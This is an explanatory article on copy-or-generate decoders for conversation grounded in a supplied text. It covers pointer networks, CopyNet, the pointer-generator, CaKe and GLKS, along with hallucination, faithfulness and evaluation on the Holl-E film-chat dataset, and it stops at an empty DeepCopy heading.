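# Copy-or-generate decoding for conversation grounded in a supplied text

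## Conversation from a supplied text, and how replies go beyond it

Grounded conversation is a natural language processing task in which a program takes the content of its replies from a supplied document, called the background text, such as a repair manual, a product page or a set of film reviews. A program that writes replies in its own words may add things the text does not say, while one that repeats the text's words may produce replies that read badly or miss the question.

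A decoder is the part of a model that produces the reply, one unit at a time. A copy-or-generate decoder can take wording from the background text or produce its own, and at each step a component called a switch chooses between the two or weighs them. Researchers developed these decoders for summaries and chat between 2016 and 2019, and related methods returned in 2025 and 2026 as ways of making large language models quote accurately.

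*RefNet* (Meng, Ren and colleagues, 2019) defines the task formally. Given a background text K, which is a sequence of words, and the conversation so far C, which is a sequence of earlier turns, the system must produce the next reply, X. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because the definition does not specify how closely X has to keep to K.

For *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems*, Moghe, Arora and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write Holl-E, a dataset of 9,071 chats about 921 films. Each worker played both speakers, writing freely as Speaker 1. As Speaker 2, whose lines a system must learn to produce, the worker had to pick a sentence from a plot summary, a review, viewers' comments or a table of facts, and could add a few words at either end to make it fit. Speaker 2's replies are therefore mostly quotation, and the dataset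 records which span (an unbroken run of words in the background text) each reply came from.

### One exchange and three replies

In one of these chats, two people are discussing *Meet the Fockers*, a 2004 comedy, and one says they heard it was "a pretty successful movie overall". Meng and colleagues report three systems' replies. An extractor, which can only return a span of the background text, gave "$279,167,575". A system that copies or generates one word at a time gave "i agree, ben stiller, go see 'meet the fockers'". RefNet, which can copy a whole span and generate words around it, gave "it made $279,167,575 at the box office".

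The word-by-word reply is odd because it doesn't answer the other speaker, even though nearly all of its words are in the background text. In that text, a reviewer recommends the film to people who like Ben Stiller. The system dropped the "if you like", so the reply recommends the film to someone who is already talking about it.

RefNet's reply is plainly the best of the three, but the background supports it less well than it seems to. In the background as printed in the paper, the sum has no label. The text reads "i think it was $ 279,167,575 awards ascap film", and the words "box office" appear only later, in the name of an award. Moghe and colleagues had merged the reviews, comments, plot and fact table into one document, which is probably how the figure lost its label. A human reader would reasonably guess that the figure is the film's takings, but it covers only North America. The film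 took about $279 million there and about $523 million worldwide, so anyone who reads the reply as a worldwide total will be misled.

### Faithful, true, unsupported, contradicted

A reply is faithful if the background text supports every claim in it, whether or not the text is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reply that is true but unfaithful. The text says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A reply can also be faithful but false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a sentence that wrongly named David Nutter as the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, so answering "David Nutter" would be faithful to the text.

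Unsupported content is anything a reply asserts that the background text does not say or imply. Some of it contradicts the text. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an article says that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations and the summary says the company exceeded them. Other unsupported content merely adds. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article on the choice of a candidate for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election. One model's summary supplied "2016", which was correct. (The same summary called the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, "Zac Goldwin".)

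Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary and are factually right. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, count any addition that a reader cannot verify from the text as a fault, even if it is true. Maynez and colleagues' own results weaken the case for accepting additions, at least for 2020 models, because over 90% of the additions their annotators found were wrong. Current models have far more knowledge, so the proportion would surely differ today. The stricter rule still seems more useful for grounded conversation, because whoever supplied the text wanted replies to be based on it, and readers usually cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one.

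### How a decoder chooses words

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a fixed list of tokens it can produce, its vocabulary; RefNet's had 25,000 entries. In the systems of the 2010s one network, the encoder, turns each token of the background text and the conversation into a list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, then writes the reply. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The program picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random from the likelier ones, appends it to the reply and runs the decoder again. It stops when the decoder produces a marker for the end of the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

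P(X | C, K) = P(x₁ | C, K) × P(x₂ | x₁, C, K) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, C, K) × …

Attention connects this loop to the background text. At each step the decoder scores every source token by comparing it with the decoder's current state. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Three source words with scores of 3, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The decoder uses these weights to average the source tokens' lists of numbers, and the average feeds into the probabilities for the next token. Current large language models apply attention many times per step, over one long sequence containing the document, the conversation and the unfinished reply, but they still choose a token and run again in the same loop.

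Attention therefore influences the choice of word without restricting it. A decoder can put nearly all its attention weight on "$279,167,575" and still produce a different number, because its output probabilities cover the entire vocabulary. Copying mechanisms instead use the attention weights as the probabilities of copying each source word.

### Why likely words go beyond the source

Training adjusts a model to make the replies people wrote more probable. As Maynez and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily reward faithfulness. The training score goes up when the model predicts the human's next word, whether or not the background text supports that word.

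That matters more because most human replies don't keep to the text. Dziri and colleagues had two linguists label 200 replies from each of three standard datasets of grounded conversation (Holl-E was not among them). Between 62% and 67% of the human replies contained something the text did not support. Much of this was ordinary talk, such as opinions, feelings and personal experience. The linguists then labelled replies from models trained on the same data, and nearly all the models went beyond the text more often than the humans had. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 did so in 81% of its replies, compared with 62% for humans. The one clear exception was CTRL, a model whose training steered it towards the source. It went beyond the text in only 36% of its replies on that dataset, but 42% of its replies were faithful to the text and ignored the conversation, mostly because they copied large chunks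 of the text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-fitted model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They relate generation to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting by calling a statement valid when its probability is above a threshold. They show that the rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes, so a model will also generate errors when the sorting is hard. The worst case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

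A background text ought to help, since it puts the fact in front of the model, but what the model learned in training still competes with that text. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that one should walk, because short distances and walking go together in the training text, although washing a car requires bringing it. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These error rates do not depend on the paper's mathematical model, which is less persuasive because it assumes a good part of what one would want shown, namely that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers.

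Conversation seems to worsen the competition between the supplied text and what a model has learned. Jeripity Venkata showed models a single sentence contradicting what they had learned, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model's own earlier answer was already in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models resisted more when the fact was well known. The contradicting sentences were false, so rejecting them was arguably sensible, but a system meant to report what its document says should not reject them.

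A model can become more accurate without relying more closely on the supplied text. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one on questions about scientific papers, which raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 52.4%. They then edited the papers so that the right answer changed. Among the questions the model had originally answered correctly, it kept the old answer 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before training. The increase was largest where the model had already favoured that answer without seeing the paper. Models that search for their own sources can also hallucinate. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in about 30% of cases for the strongest set-up they tested, on questions chosen to be hard.

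### Generating, extracting and combining them

A purely generative system produces every word from its vocabulary, with all the risks just described. A purely extractive system predicts a start and end position in the background text and returns the text between them. It cannot invent a figure, but it can choose the wrong one or return a sentence without the context that gives it its meaning. It also cannot add words such as "yes" or "it made" to the text it selects.

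Moghe and colleagues compared the approaches on Holl-E by asking people to rate 100 replies from each system from 1 to 5. A generator that never saw the background text scored 2.06 for specificity, since it tended to make remarks that would suit any film. Given the right source passage, an extractor scored 3.76 and a word-by-word copier 3.33. Raters found the copier's replies more human-looking, scoring them 4.10 against the extractor's 3.78. These gaps are modest and the sample is small, but they fit the box-office replies, where the extractor found the right material and added nothing to it.

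The obvious approach is to let one decoder both copy and generate. It could generate "it made", copy the sum from the source, then generate "at the box office". The copied part keeps the source's exact wording, and the generated words turn it into a reply. But the generated words also make claims, and here the claim that the sum is the film's takings comes entirely from them.

### The usual scores

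Most experiments in this field report overlap scores, which count the words a system's reply shares with a reference reply written by a person.

- **BLEU** measures what share of the reply's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for replies that are too short. It gives no credit for a good reply in different words.
- **ROUGE** looks mainly at how much of the reference the reply recovers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed. It treats a wrong name as one missing word among many.
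- **F1** combines two shares, the part of the reply's words found in the reference and the part of the reference's words found in the reply, into one number that is high only if both are. In Meng and colleagues' tests it covers only the extracted span, so it ignores everything the system wrote around it.
- **Exact match** is the percentage of replies identical to the reference, usually after tidying up capitals and punctuation. It suits short factual answers and is nearly useless for conversation, where few good replies are word-for-word the same.
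- **Perplexity** measures how surprised a model is by a given text: a model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. It describes how well the model predicts someone else's words, and leaves out whether the model's own replies are supported, or any good.

Suppose the reference reply in the box-office exchange is "it made $279,167,575 at the box office", with the dollar figure counted as one word. A reply with the wrong figure and the other six words right gets an F1 of 0.86, while a reply containing only the correct figure gets 0.25. Both replies score zero on exact match.

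Real systems produce the same effect. Maynez and colleagues show a summary of the London article by a model that could copy single words. It begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The party and the first name are wrong, and Goldsmith had only won his own party's nomination. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the same model averaged 30.0 over 500 articles.

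Overlap scores also depend on which reference replies the tester has. Moghe and colleagues collected several acceptable replies for 78% of their test turns and scored each system's reply against the closest one. The same extractor's BLEU score rose from 28.85 to 34.98.

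## Copying one word at a time

The idea of copying by attention came from work on geometry problems. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) trained a network to take a list of scattered points and name the ones on the outer boundary, in order. An ordinary decoder picks from a fixed list of outputs, so it needs retraining whenever the number of points changes. They noticed that the attention weights already fell on the right points, so they dropped the fixed list and used the weights to pick each point. On sets of 50 points, their network got the boundary exactly right 72.6% of the time, against 38.9% for a similar network with ordinary attention. But a pointer network, like the extractor in the box-office exchange, can only output things found in its input.

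Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, combined pointing with ordinary generation in a system called CopyNet. At each step CopyNet gives one score to every word in its vocabulary and another to every position in the source text. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, Z, so that copying and generating compete for the same probability:

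P(w) = (e^(generating score of w) + sum of e^(copying score) over the positions where w occurs) / Z

If a word is in both the vocabulary and the source, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of generating it and copying it. After CopyNet copies a word, it feeds the decoder the encoder's hidden state at that word's position, which tends to make the next word in the source the most likely next output. The training examples have no labels showing when to copy. When the next word of the human-written response occurs in the source, training raises the copying scores for that word.

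Gu and colleagues tested CopyNet on an early form of grounded reply, with patterns such as "hi, my name is X" answered by "hi, X". When the names and dates in the test had never appeared in training, CopyNet gave exactly the expected reply 50.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a network with attention but no copying.

In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) simplified the design into the pointer-generator network, which they built to summarise news articles. One number between 0 and 1, p_gen, sets how much of the probability goes to generating, and the rest goes to copying. They reused the decoder's existing attention weights as the copying probabilities. The change added 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million. They preferred an explicit switch to CopyNet's competition between scores because the switch can raise or lower the probability of all generated words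 at once.

Their comparison network, which had attention but no copying, made the kinds of errors they wanted to fix. Summarising a story about Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, it printed a placeholder for unknown words in place of his name and turned his promise to thwart criminals into a plan to "destabilize nigeria's economy". "Thwart" was in the vocabulary but rare. The pointer-generator got the name and the verb right, and raised the average ROUGE-1 score from 31.33 to 36.44. Adding a penalty for attending to the same words repeatedly raised it to 39.53. Using the first three sentences of each article as the summary scored 40.34.

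### The conversational version

Moghe and colleagues gave the pointer-generator a second encoder because a system for grounded conversation reads both the background and the conversation, whereas a summariser reads only one text. One recurrent network reads the background and produces a list of numbers, h_i, for each word i. The other reads the last three turns of the conversation as a single sequence and produces a list g_j for each word j.

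At each step t the decoder has a current state, s_t, which is its running record of what it has read and written. From that state it computes attention weights over the background words, a_i, and their weighted average, r_t:

e_i = vᵀ tanh(W_r h_i + U s_t + b_r)

a_i = exp(e_i) / (sum of exp(e_k) over all background words k)

r_t = sum of a_i h_i over all background words i

It does the same for the conversation, with a separate set of adjustable numbers, to get weights m_j and an average c_t:

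f_j = vᵀ tanh(W_c g_j + V s_t + b_c)

m_j = exp(f_j) / (sum of exp(f_k) over all conversation words k)

c_t = sum of m_j g_j over all conversation words j

The letters v, W, U, V and b stand for numbers that training adjusts, and tanh maps any value into the range from −1 to 1.

From r_t, c_t and s_t the decoder computes P_vocab, an ordinary probability for every word in its vocabulary. It then computes the switch from the same three ingredients and x_t, the word it has just written:

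p_gen = σ(w_r·r_t + w_c·c_t + w_s·s_t + w_x·x_t + b_g)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The last step mixes the two sources of words:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (sum of a_i over every position i where w occurs)

This switch is soft because the decoder adds the contributions from copying and generating for each word and compares the totals, rather than using only one of them.

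The mixture lets the decoder output a word that its vocabulary lacks. An exact sum of money is far too rare to earn a place among 50,000 common words, so its P_vocab is zero and a plain generator cannot write it. For each reply, however, the program extends the list of possible outputs to include every word in the background, and the sum can then receive probability through its attention weight. A word that is in neither the vocabulary nor the background still gets zero. (Current models work with pieces of words and can spell out any number, so they no longer need copying for this purpose, though they can also spell out a wrong one.)

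Only the background attention weights, a_i, appear in the final mixture, so the decoder cannot copy from the conversation. If the other speaker mentions an unusual name that the background lacks, the system cannot repeat it. The conversation's average, c_t, affects the switch and the vocabulary probabilities, but the choice of which background word to copy depends on the decoder's state, s_t, so the other speaker's question can influence that choice only through s_t.

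### A worked step

Take the exchange about *Meet the Fockers* from the previous section, and suppose the decoder has written "it made $" and must choose the next word. In the background, the names of some awards follow the sum, and after them comes the year "2005". Say the sum inside σ comes to −0.85, which makes p_gen 0.3. The attention weight on the takings is 0.8, and their vocabulary probability is 0. Then:

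P(279,167,575) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

In the second case, the attention falls on "2005", the year of a music award, and everything else stays the same. The table gives both cases, and all the numbers are invented.

| Next word | P_vocab | Attention mostly on the takings | P(w) | Attention mostly on the year | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 279,167,575 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
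| 2005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.80 | 0.563 |
| awards (occurs twice) | 0.01 | 0.03 + 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.03 + 0.02 | 0.038 |
| millions (not in the background) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |

When its attention is on the year, the decoder writes "it made $2005 at the box office" as confidently as it would write the correct amount. The formula favours the background word with the most attention and has no term for whether that word is correct.

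The switch can also lead to the wrong word when the attention is right. If p_gen were 0.9 and the attention were still on the takings, their probability would fall to 0.08, and "millions" would be the most probable word at 0.18.

Training partly discourages the wrong choice. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word the human wrote. If the human wrote the takings, the penalty is 0.58 when attention is on them and 3.35 when it is on the year. Over many examples, this should train the network to attend to large sums after "it made $". But this signal depends on how well the human's word matches the background, and it stops when training ends. Summing over positions weakens it further, because a word that occurs five times in a text earns the same credit whichever occurrence receives the attention.

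### The first results on Holl-E

Moghe and colleagues ran this decoder on the Holl-E film chats, which contain 90,810 turns. Reviews supplied 41.2% of Speaker 2's replies, viewers' comments 34.6%, plots 16.1% and fact tables 8.1%. One worker wrote both sides of each chat, so the chats could easily have read like someone talking to themselves. The researchers had 15 postgraduate students rate 500 chats without telling them how the chats were written. The average scores for qualities such as coherence, grammar and naturalness ranged from 4.33 to 4.57 out of 5. For the experiments, the researchers put all the chats about a film in the same data split, so every film in the test was new to the systems.

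They compared three systems:

- HRED, a generator that reads the conversation and never sees the background.
- The pointer-generator described above.
- BiDAF, an extractor designed for answering questions.

They also varied the text given to the system. In the easiest setting, it got up to 256 words from the source the human had actually used, such as the plot or a review. In the other two, it got a mixture of all the sources, cut to 256 or 1,200 words. Every version contained the span the human's reply was based on, which a deployed system could not count on. BiDAF could not run on 1,200 words because it ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

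| System and text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Human-like | Appropriate | Fluent | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRED, no text | 5.23 | 18.87 | 3.08 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 2.06 |
| Pointer-generator, relevant source | 13.92 | 25.67 | 4.10 | 3.73 | 4.03 | 3.33 |
| Pointer-generator, mixed, 256 words | 11.05 | 25.13 | – | – | – | – |
| Pointer-generator, mixed, 1,200 words | 7.51 | 17.35 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 3.42 | 2.60 |
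| BiDAF, relevant source | 28.85 | 35.91 | 3.78 | 3.71 | 4.05 | 3.76 |
| BiDAF, mixed, 256 words | 32.95 | 43.46 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.47 | 3.30 |

The overlap scores here compare each reply with a single reference, and the four ratings on the right are averages out of 5.

The extractor's BLEU score is twice the copier's. The comparison is not quite fair, because Moghe and colleagues scored BiDAF's span against the span the human had picked, leaving out the words the human had added around it. The raters, who saw the replies themselves, gave the two systems almost the same marks for appropriateness and fluency when both had the relevant source. With the mixed text, BiDAF's BLEU went up but all four of its ratings went down. The ratings are probably the better guide, although the sample is small.

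The copier's poor result on the long text is more important. With 1,200 words, its BLEU fell by almost half, and its ROUGE-L dropped below that of HRED, which was given no text. Raters also found it slightly less human than HRED. Irrelevant material alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the copier lost only half a point of ROUGE-L on the mixed text of 256 words. Most of the drop came with the extra length, when the same attention had to pick one word out of nearly five times as many.

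Later groups got similar scores from the pointer-generator on the short mixed text. Meng and colleagues report a BLEU of 13.65, and Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2019), in *Improving Background Based Conversation with Context-aware Knowledge Pre-selection*, report 13.97. All these systems are tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody would choose one for a product today. They remain useful because one can inspect their copying.

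### Copied words that missed the question

Moghe and colleagues also found that the pointer-generator copied 82.18% of the words in its replies when given the relevant source, and 71.95% when given the 1,200-word text. It had learned to reproduce long runs of text one word at a time, but in many cases those runs had nothing to do with the conversation.

In one sample chat about the comedy *Ted*, Speaker 1 asks for a similar film to watch that evening. The human recommended *22 Jump Street*. The pointer-generator, given the relevant source, produced "$ 218,628,680 i think". That source was presumably the film's fact table, which lists similar films alongside takings, awards and taglines. If so, the decoder had the right table but copied the wrong entry. Given the long text, its reply was a complaint about product placement. BiDAF's answer was *The Hangover* in one setting and *21 Jump Street*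 in the other.

In a chat about *Jaws*, Speaker 1 says they didn't get the backstory of Quint, the shark hunter. The pointer-generator replied "brody is stunned and alerts quint", which names the right man but doesn't explain his backstory. BiDAF did no better, returning a passage about the shark circling the boat. HRED, which had no text to draw on, replied "mary poppens is bangin!!!" In a chat about *Creed*, the pointer-generator reproduced the human's reply word for word when given the relevant source, but copied a reviewer's first-person praise for the director when given the long text.

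These copied replies would all do well on a test of whether their words come from the background. The reply about *Ted* is probably also faithful, if the fact table labels the sum as the film's takings, but it fails because nobody asked what the film had earned.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the decoder's state. At each step the pointer-generator compares its query, s_t, with every background word. That state has to encode the earlier words of the reply, what comes next and the gist of the conversation, and the conversation fades as the network keeps updating the state. This fits the formulas above, in which the other speaker's words do not directly enter the background attention. It also fits their examples. When asked outright how much *Scary Movie 3* made at the box office, with the words "box office" next to the sum in the background, the pointer-generator answered "It made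 $110,000,082." When asked "What about that ending?" in a chat about *The Mist*, it produced "They this how the mob mentality and religion turn people into monsters." Zhang and colleagues instead used the conversation itself as the query to choose the relevant background, and much of the later work concentrated on finding the passage first.

Training is a separate cause of the heavy copying. See and colleagues found that p_gen, the probability of generating a word rather than copying it, rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 as their summariser trained, but averaged 0.17 on new articles. During training the network receives the human's previous word at every step, which pulls it back to the human's phrasing whenever that departs from the article. At test time it receives only its own previous word, and once it has started copying a sentence, it tends to continue. As a result, 35% of the sentences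 in its summaries were whole sentences from the article, against 1.3% in the human summaries.

Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suggests that the network learns to copy early in training and then relies on copying, which leaves the generating half undertrained. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, report a result consistent with that. When they altered the switch to force a pointer-generator to generate, it produced simple paraphrases together with factual errors and invented content. So copying had hidden how poorly the model generated text, and raising p_gen would not have produced better replies.

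### Broken units and joined fragments

A title, a date or a clause means something only as a whole, but the mixture formula does not treat it as a unit. Meng and colleagues show a pointer-generator reply that answers a question with the wrong item from the background, the title "scary movie 4", and puts a comma in the middle of it. The decoder chooses each word without considering the words to come, so a stray word from the vocabulary can enter at any step. If the decoder draws words at random and gives the next word of a quotation a probability of 0.9 each time, a ten-word quotation survives intact only about 35% of the time. Always taking the likeliest word is safer, but the quotation still breaks if another word scores higher at a single step. The reply that recommended *Meet the Fockers* without the reviewer's "if you like" came from a model that Zhang and colleagues derived from the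 pointer-generator.

The opposite fault is joining words from different places in the source. Gu and colleagues noticed that CopyNet often assembled its summaries from segments that were far apart, and took this as a sign of sophistication, which it sometimes was. But one of their examples is a Chinese article that says magnesium batteries store more energy than lithium ones, and that it is still too early to mass-produce them and replace lithium. In their English translation, CopyNet's summary reads "mass production of it will replace lithium batteries". It copied the words for mass production, replacing and lithium batteries from the article but left out "too early".

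See and colleagues' showcase example has the same fault. They present the pointer-generator's summary of the Buhari story as accurate but repetitive, before they added the penalty for repetition. It begins by saying that Buhari "plans to aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". The article says that corruption has plagued the whole country and that Buhari promises to curb violence in the northeast. The summary's sentence is wrong, although nearly every word of it is in the article. Another of their summaries, about a rugby signing, describes the new player as "something of a coup for munster and head coach anthony foley". The article calls the signing a coup for Munster, then begins a new clause in which Foley gives his opinion of the player. The decoder copied the article word for word but stopped too soon.

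These errors tend to happen where copied fragments are joined. See and colleagues found that p_gen was highest at the beginnings of sentences, at the joins between fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, examined pointer-generator summaries by hand and statistically. They likewise attributed the factual errors to attention moving wrongly from one part of the article to another. The errors are hard to spot because the sentences are grammatical, since the generating half of the network can connect two pieces fluently whether or not they belong together.

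### The same mixture in current models

Pointers went out of use once language models consisted mainly of attention layers, which seemed to copy well enough. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that attention layers alone are not enough. They added a copying component to models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained them from scratch. The switch is an extra "copy" entry in the vocabulary, whose probability sets the initial weight on copying. A second number returns some of that weight to generation if nothing in the text fits. If the copy entry gets 0.8 and a quarter of that is returned, the weight on copying is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Using See and colleagues' switch or CopyNet's shared competition instead gave equal or slightly worse results, so the choice between these two designs from 2016 and 2017 seems to matter little.

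The copying component sometimes greatly improved a model's ability to find things in long texts. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in filler of up to 64,000 tokens. A model whose attention layers could see only the last 256 tokens found it 14.3% of the time without the component and 99.4% with it. For a model that could attend to the whole text, the rate rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%. These results don't show that the component would solve the pointer-generator's trouble with 1,200 words, because the filler contained nothing else plausible to copy. By contrast, the decoder that answered a request for a recommendation with $218,628,680 had to choose among several plausible entries.

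Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025) designed *CoCoLex* to directly improve faithfulness in legal question answering, without any training. The method compares the model's internal state at each step with its states at every position in the supplied text, and tokens that followed similar states get a higher copying probability. The less confident the model is, the more weight copying gets. Specifically, the weight on generating is e raised to minus the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (how spread out they are), divided by the largest possible entropy. On five legal datasets and two models of 7 billion parameters, the method improved both correctness and faithfulness over ordinary decoding, most clearly in long answers.

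By this formula the weight on copying can never exceed 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and in practice it should be far lower. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 splits its probability evenly between ten words, the weight on copying is only about 0.2. A more serious problem with using confidence as the switch is that a model can give high probability to something it learned in training that doesn't match the document. Its entropy is then low, so the method puts almost all the weight on generating.

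## Finding the right passage before copying

The pointer-generator recomputes its attention at every word, so it writes the first word without a plan for the whole sentence. *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2019) plots the attention of an improved pointer-generator over one background text as it writes a reply. The attention fell on two passages at first, settled on the wrong one, and moved away too late to correct the reply.

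CaKe, GLKS and DeepCopy, all from 2019, keep the pointer-generator's mixture of copying and generating but change how the decoder finds the words to copy.

### CaKe: matching the background to the conversation

CaKe is the system Zhang and colleagues built to make the conversation itself the query. It starts from the same material as the conversational pointer-generator, a list of numbers h_i for each background word and g_j for each conversation word. Before writing anything, it scores every background word against every conversation word:

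S_ij = w · [h_i ; g_j ; h_i ⊙ g_j]

The semicolons join lists end to end, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and w holds numbers that training adjusts. CaKe uses these scores in two ways. For each background word it averages the conversation's lists, weighted towards the conversation words that match best, which gives q_i. It also takes each background word's best score against any conversation word, turns the best scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the whole background with them, which gives b. It then joins the results:

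z_i = [h_i ; q_i ; h_i ⊙ q_i ; h_i ⊙ b]

If the other speaker asks about "that ending", the word "ending" in a review should now stand out. A recurrent network reads the z_i in order and produces a vector m_i for each word that also reflects the neighbouring words.

At each step of the reply, CaKe joins m_i to the decoder's state and the previous word, giving d_i, and passes the d_i through another recurrent network to get u_i. The copying probabilities are:

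P_background(i) = exp(w_p · [z_i ; m_i ; d_i ; u_i]) / (sum of the same over all background words)

These replace the attention weights in the pointer-generator's mixture. They still change with every word, but z_i and m_i stay fixed throughout the reply.

On Holl-E's short mixed text, CaKe raised BLEU from the pointer-generator's 13.97 to 26.17, about level with the extractor BiDAF at 27.44. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the replies, and their printed examples are less impressive than the scores. Asked about the ending of *The Mist*, CaKe replied "One of the best horror films I've seen in a long, long time", which doesn't describe the ending. In another chat it produced "I agree, Fun, August, action movie", which they describe as the closest to the human's reply. They also note that CaKe writes "I agree" and "I know" very often.

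### GLKS: one topic for the whole reply

GLKS, short for Global-to-Local Knowledge Selection, goes further by choosing a part of the background for the whole reply. It first blends the conversation's final state into the numbers for every word. Then it scores each background word against each conversation word and keeps the best score:

M_ij = vᵀ tanh(W₁ h_i + W₂ g_j)

w_i = largest M_ij over all conversation words j

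A single word says little about a topic, so GLKS cuts the background into windows of four words and adds up the scores in each. The usual exponentials turn these sums into a probability P(L) for each window L. GLKS also averages the numbers inside each window, giving n_L, and combines the windows into what Ren and colleagues call a topic transition vector:

T = sum of P(L) · n_L over all windows L

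T helps to set the decoder's starting state. At every later step, the decoder combines T with its current state and the previous word to form the query it uses to search the background, so the same T influences every word.

The selection is soft because T blends all the windows in proportion to their probabilities. The summariser in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018) uses a hard mask instead. A separate selector gives every source word a probability, and the decoder cannot copy any word whose probability falls below a threshold. The mask prevents drift into irrelevant text, but the decoder cannot recover a passage that the selector wrongly excluded.

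Training GLKS's selector requires some indication of which windows were right. Holl-E has such labels, but most datasets don't, so Ren and colleagues used distant supervision, in which a simple rule produces approximate labels. Their rule scores each window by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words it shares with the human's reply divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. A softmax turns these scores into target probabilities, and training penalises the difference between the targets and P(L). After ten passes over the data with this penalty alone, they add the ordinary word-by-word penalty and a term meant to offset label errors by keeping the word probabilities spread out.

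The labels are rough because common words count as much as informative ones. Suppose again that the human's reply was "it made $279,167,575 at the box office". The window "279,167,575 awards ascap film" shares one word with the reply, out of ten distinct words across the two, for a similarity of 0.1. A useless window such as "at the end it" would share three out of eight, for a similarity of 0.375. The target probabilities are also nearly equal across windows. A text of 256 words has 64 windows, and by the published formula a window identical to the reply would get a probability of about 4%, against 1.5% for a window that shared no words with it.

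Even so, the rule helps. This table gives ROUGE-L scores on Holl-E against a single reference reply, as Ren and colleagues report them.

| System | Relevant source | Mixed, 256 words | Mixed, 1,200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 25.08 | 25.67 | 17.60 |
| CaKe | 37.48 | 36.01 | ran out of memory |
| GLKS without global selection | – | 36.91 | – |
| GLKS without distant supervision | – | 36.47 | – |
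| GLKS | 38.69 | 39.63 | 30.36 |

Without distant supervision, the selector did no better than having no selector. Global selection accounts for only about 3 of the 14 points that GLKS gained over the pointer-generator on the short mixed text. The rest came from other changes to the network, including blending the conversation into the background early on, which is a kind of pre-selection that takes little computation.

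Human raters saw a larger difference. Ren and colleagues had three workers judge the replies to each of 500 test turns. At least two of the three called the reply appropriate in 219 cases for GLKS, against 111 for the version without global selection. This is strong evidence that choosing a topic first makes replies more relevant, though more than half the replies from GLKS, the best system, still didn't get two votes.

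In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, about the sequel to *Home Alone*, Speaker 1 remarks that the hotel staff didn't believe Kevin. The version without global selection replied that the film was a carbon copy of the original but better. GLKS replied "so true, later that evening, he intends to access kevin's room" and went on to describe how Kevin fools the concierge. It had found the right scene, but nothing in the conversation explains which evening this is or who "he" is. The researchers also found that GLKS and its rivals tended to reuse the same passage after the conversation had moved on.

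Later work splits the task into more steps. The method in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) selects all the relevant spans and sorts them into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write. It then writes one sentence at a time from that plan.

### DeepCopy: pointers over several facts

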